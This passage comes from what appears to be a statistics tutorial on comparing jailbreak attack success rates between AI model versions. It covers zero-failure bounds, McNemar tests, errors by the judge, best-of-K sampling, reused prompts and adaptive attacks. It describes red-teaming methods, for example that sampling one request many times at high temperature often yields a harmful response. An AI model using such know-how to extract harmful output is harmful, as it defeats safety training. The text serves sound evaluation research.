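The rule of three gives a more sensible limit. If a version fails on a share $p$ of the population, the chance of seeing no failures on $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so larger values of $p$ are implausible. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody suffered the harm being studied. For 200 prompts, the upper limit is 1.5% for each version. The same limit applies to the difference between versions, because a gap of more than 1.5 points in either direction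 would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a disagreement on one or more prompts.

Repeated runs lower the upper limit on the failure rate only for the fixed set of prompts. If a version answers each of the 200 prompts five times without failing, its average failure rate on those prompts is at most about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The limit for the population of prompts is still 1.5%, because the version could fail every time on 1% of all prompts, none of which happened to be in the test. More runs on the same 200 prompts would not reveal this.

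A test with no failures is also weak evidence that a new version has halved a small failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set. A test with no failures is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. By Kaur's formula, raising the second ratio to ten would take about 4,600 prompts.

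Kaur points out that a more discriminating test requires fewer resources than a longer one. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe version and 10% of the time against a safe one. One unsuccessful campaign then gives about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts give for distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from a rate of 0.05%.

Rare failures are almost as much of a problem for the interval as no failures. Suppose the old version never fails and the new one fails on 1% of prompts in the population. With 200 prompts, the pair-based 95% interval covers the true difference only 86.5% of the time, mainly because 13% of test sets contain no failures.

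McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, avoids the normal approximation. It ignores the prompts on which both versions fail or both hold. Let $b$ be the number on which only the new version fails and $c$ the number on which only the old one does. If the versions are equally safe, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin. When $b$ and $c$ differ, the two-sided p-value is

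$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\Big(\frac{1}{2}\Big)^{b+c}$$

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, five of 100 harmful prompts went from refused to not refused and none went the other way. The pair-based interval for the change runs from 0.7 to 9.3 percentage points and excludes zero, but McNemar's exact p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level. When all the disagreements are in one direction, the exact test reaches significance only if there are at least six of them.

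The exact test is too strict, however. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated error rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and success probability, with 10 to 100 pairs. The table shows how often three versions of the test reject a true hypothesis at a nominal 5%:

| Version of McNemar's test | Average error rate | Highest error rate |
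|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Normal approximation | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in these calculations, and Fagerland and colleagues recommend it over the exact test. For the five changed prompts it gives 0.0625 − 0.03125 = 0.031, so the change is significant at the 5% level. The averages are low partly because many of the combinations have probabilities close to 0 or 1, but red-team tests of well-defended models are also in that range.

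McNemar's test corrects the normal approximation but not the overestimate of the variance. On a fixed set of prompts, it is conservative for the same reason as the pair-based interval. If the old version always fails on five prompts and the new one always fails on five others, the split is 5 to 5 in every repetition, but the test allows for as much variation as in ten coin tosses.

A p-value also doesn't measure how large the difference might be. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared several methods for computing intervals on simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. For a single model and 100 questions, the usual 95% interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, averaged over accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. Resampling the questions (the bootstrap) did no better. They recommend the Wilson score interval, which is 0 to 1.9% for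 zero failures in 200 trials, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally plausible.

When two models answered the same questions, only the Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage in small samples. The preferred version models the correlation between the two models' results. A simpler version, which treats the models separately, is described as a reasonable substitute, although it gives wider intervals. Miller relies on the normal approximation throughout but also suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, so the two papers disagree less than the later one's title implies. In red-team comparisons, the number of prompts on which the versions disagree matters more than the total number of prompts, so even 1,000 prompts are a small sample if the versions disagree on only four.

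### Many comparisons at once

A tester who makes many comparisons should expect some false alarms. A report on ten harm categories, each with its own prompts, has a 40% chance of showing at least one significant change even if nothing has changed and every test has an error rate of exactly 5%.

Comparing several models on one set of questions creates the same problem. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six paired comparisons was significant in 19% of the simulations. The figure would be 26% if the six tests were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in three of them.

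The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. This lowered the rate in the simulation to 4.2%. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

Mandujano Reyes then reanalysed published answers from six small open models to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Of the 15 paired comparisons, five were significant without correction and three with either correction. One of those three is fragile, because a mixed model fitted to the same data gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033.

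In a larger comparison, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) tested all 36 pairs of nine models, using their published accuracy on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points) would each be significant if tested alone, but were not significant after Holm's correction.

Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, so the tests treated the models as if they had answered different questions. All three gaps had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, which is close enough to 0.05 that a paired analysis might well have found the gaps significant. The reanalysis therefore shows how much the correction matters, but it is weak evidence that the neighbouring models are equally good.

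In a safety report with ten categories, the Bonferroni correction raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.81, which makes every interval 43% wider, so more real regressions go undetected. A developer looking for regressions before a release would do better to leave the first round uncorrected and retest the flagged categories with new prompts and runs. Published claims that one category improved, or that one model is the safest of several, should use the correction.

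### Errors by the judge

Everything so far takes the judge's verdicts as correct. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate at which a version produces the undesired behaviour. The judge flags a share $t$ of the responses that really are harmful (its true positive rate) and a share $f$ of those that are not (its false positive rate). The flagged responses are the harmful ones that the judge caught and the harmless ones that it misread, so the expected attack success rate is

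$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)=f+(t-f)\,\alpha$$

If the judge has the same $t$ and $f$ for both versions, the expected difference is $t-f$ times the true one. With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, the 20-point improvement in the running example shrinks to an expected 16 points, but its direction is still correct.

The direction can also be wrong if the judge's error rates depend on the version. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The judge flags the second system's responses more readily, so the expected attack success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. From these figures, $t$ is 0.76 and $f$ is 0.16 for the first system, and they are 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

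No variance estimate accounts for that 14-point gap, because the judge's uneven errors shift the average difference. With 2,000 prompts the margin of error would be about 3 points, so the interval would almost never contain the true difference of zero.

Chouldechova and colleagues collect evidence that judges' errors differ between models. One study of attacks found that two kinds of judge often mistook a type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% and 36%. Safety training often changes the style and length of refusals, so judges' errors can also differ between two versions of one model.

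A tester who knows $t$ and $f$ can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-f}{t-f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this kind of correction and gives an interval for the result. In its example, the judge misses 10% of the positive cases and wrongly marks 30% of the negative ones as positive. Such a judge overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it. If a model's true failure rate were 2%, the measured rate would be about 31%.

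The two error rates have to be estimated from responses that people have labelled. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates them from a small labelled set and uses them to adjust the pass mark instead of the score. If a model may fail on at most 5% of prompts, and the judge has $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, the pass mark for the judged failure rate becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%.

To compare versions, the tester needs separate error rates for each one, and the uncertainty in these rates soon becomes the largest source of error. Suppose the two systems that score 0.46 and 0.60 are tested on 1,000 prompts each, their successes are unrelated, and experts label 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each system. The corrected difference is correctly centred on zero, but its margin of error is about 20 points. If the experts instead labelled both systems' responses to 100 random prompts, again 200 labels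 in total, their verdicts alone would give a margin of about 14 points. Prediction-powered inference with the same labels would give about 11.

Correcting with error rates is therefore a poor use of new labels when the judge is as weak as this one. It makes more sense with a very accurate judge, or when the labels already exist and no random sample is available. In either case, the labels must include responses from the new version.

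A perfect judge can still give misleading scores if the prompts are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts on political activities from a published test of attack methods. They concluded that answering one would clearly break the provider's policy, answering seven might, and answering the other two would not. On prompts like these, a model version that no longer refuses harmless questions would appear to have become less safe.

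### One response against the best of many

Two attack success rates can also differ because testers count success differently. A tester may generate one response per prompt, or generate $K$ responses and count a success if any is harmful, as in Fail@k. If each response is independently harmful with probability $p$, the probability of a success with $K$ responses is $1-(1-p)^K$.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a published comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers who ran the comparison generated 392 responses to each prompt for the first method and judged the most promising one, but they judged a single response per prompt for the second. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

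To separate the two explanations, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models. They generated 49 responses to each of 100 prompts at each of 49 temperatures, the setting that controls how random the text is. For the larger model, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance of success to others that had almost none, and over 49 attempts that small chance becomes large.

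They also sent 160 requests 50 times each at a high temperature, without any attack method. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was harmful. The study that supplied the requests had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, with a slightly different judge.

Comparisons of versions are open to the same mistake. In the running example, the attack success rates depend on the number of attempts as follows:

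| A prompt counts as a success if | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single response is harmful | 35% | 15% | −20 points |
| At least one of 5 is harmful | 70% | 54% | −16 points |
| At least one of 50 is harmful | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0 |

If the developer had published a rate of 35% from single responses and later tested the new version with five attempts per prompt, the new version would seem 19 points worse. Using the same number of attempts per prompt for both versions removes this error, and the pair-based formula then applies to the new scores.

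The choice of $K$, the number of attempts per prompt, affects the comparison and can even reverse which version looks safer. Suppose one version always fails on 20% of prompts and never on the rest, while another fails 5% of the time on every prompt. The second version is safer against someone who tries each prompt once. But someone who tries each prompt 50 times would succeed on about 92% of prompts against the second version, and still only 20% against the first. The tester has to choose $K$ to match the threat that matters, before seeing the results.

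### Prompts that broke the old version

Many red-team collections consist of prompts that once worked. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 candidate prompts once each on the old version, keeps the roughly 200 that succeed, and runs the new version on those 200. The old version's recorded attack success rate on them is 100% because the tester kept only the successes. If every prompt succeeds 20% of the time against both versions, the new version's rate will be about 20%, and it will seem to have improved by 80 points. The interval for the change would run from about −86 to −74 points, even though the true difference is zero.

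Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Many of the old version's recorded failures were due to bad luck, which does not carry over to the next run. Running the old version again on the 200 prompts corrects the comparison, because it also scores about 20% the second time and the difference disappears.

A second run does not cure everything if the versions have different weaknesses. Suppose that on half of the 1,000 candidates the old version fails 30% of the time and the new one 10%, and that on the other half the rates are reversed. Both versions fail on 20% of the candidates overall. The first attempts against the old version succeed on about 150 prompts from the half where it is weak and 50 from the other half. The possible comparisons then give these results:

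| Comparison | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kept prompts, recorded failures reused | 100% | 15% | −85 points |
| 200 kept prompts, old version run again | 25% | 15% | −10 points |
| All 1,000 candidates, both versions run | 20% | 20% | 0 |

After the second run, the interval is −18 to −2 points. It excludes zero because the kept prompts over-represent the old version's weaknesses. Excluding zero is correct for the fixed-set target, because the new version is 10 points better on those 200 prompts. A developer can use the second row to find out whether old attacks still work, but would need the third row to make a claim about attacks in general.

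The selection also misses weaknesses that only the new version has, because a prompt enters the collection only if the old version has failed on it. If the developer has trained the new version on the collected prompts, its score on them is an even poorer guide to its performance on other prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this kind of overlap between test and training data as enough to invalidate a comparison.

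The best protection is to keep every candidate prompt, including the unsuccessful ones, and test both versions on a random sample of them. If only the successful prompts were kept, the tester can collect a matching set that broke the new version and run each version on the other's set. In the example above, both would score 15%. The o1-preview study used a similar method, testing the prompts found at each reasoning setting only at the other settings. Prompts collected against an unrelated third model also avoid favouring either version, unless one of them shares that model's weaknesses.

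### Attacks tailored to each version

Serious attackers adapt to the model they target, so a tester may want to develop separate attacks against each version. The two versions then receive different prompts, and the results are paired by goal instead, such as obtaining one particular piece of dangerous information. The pair-based formula still applies, with $n$ as the number of goals.

A run now includes the whole search for an attack as well as the final response. Suppose the search for one goal finds a working prompt half the time, and a working prompt succeeds in 90% of attempts. A tester who searches once and then sends that prompt five times will see very consistent results. The standard error calculated from those five responses would be only about a fifth of the correct one for the goal, because it leaves out the variation between searches. To estimate the fixed-set variance, the tester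 has to run the search from the beginning at least twice for each goal and version.

Both versions must also be attacked with equal effort. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the system under test, from transfer attacks, developed on another system. Suppose attacks developed on the old version succeed for 60% of goals on that version and 20% on the new one, but fresh attacks developed on the new version succeed for 55%. Against an attacker who adapts, the improvement is 5 percentage points rather than 40. Comparing 60% with 20% mixes a direct attack with a transfer attack, which is the same flaw as reusing prompts selected on the old version. The number of attempts, computing budget and stopping rule should also be the same for both versions.

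Some attacks use the same text for every goal. If the tester develops one such text per version, all the goals depend on the same two searches, and the whole test is in effect a single cluster. If success rates vary between repeated searches with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between the versions has a standard error of at least 14 points, whether the test has 50 goals or 5,000. No formula can estimate this variation from one search per version. With five independent searches per version, the minimum falls to about 6 points.

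Testers often develop several such texts and report the most successful. If ten texts all have a true success rate of 30% and the tester tries each on the same 200 goals, the best will score about 35% by luck alone, provided their errors are independent. A version that faced ten texts would therefore look about 5 points worse than an equally safe version that faced only one. The tester can prevent this by choosing the text on one half of the goals and measuring its success on the other half. Even then, choosing from ten texts can produce a stronger attack, so both versions should face the same number.
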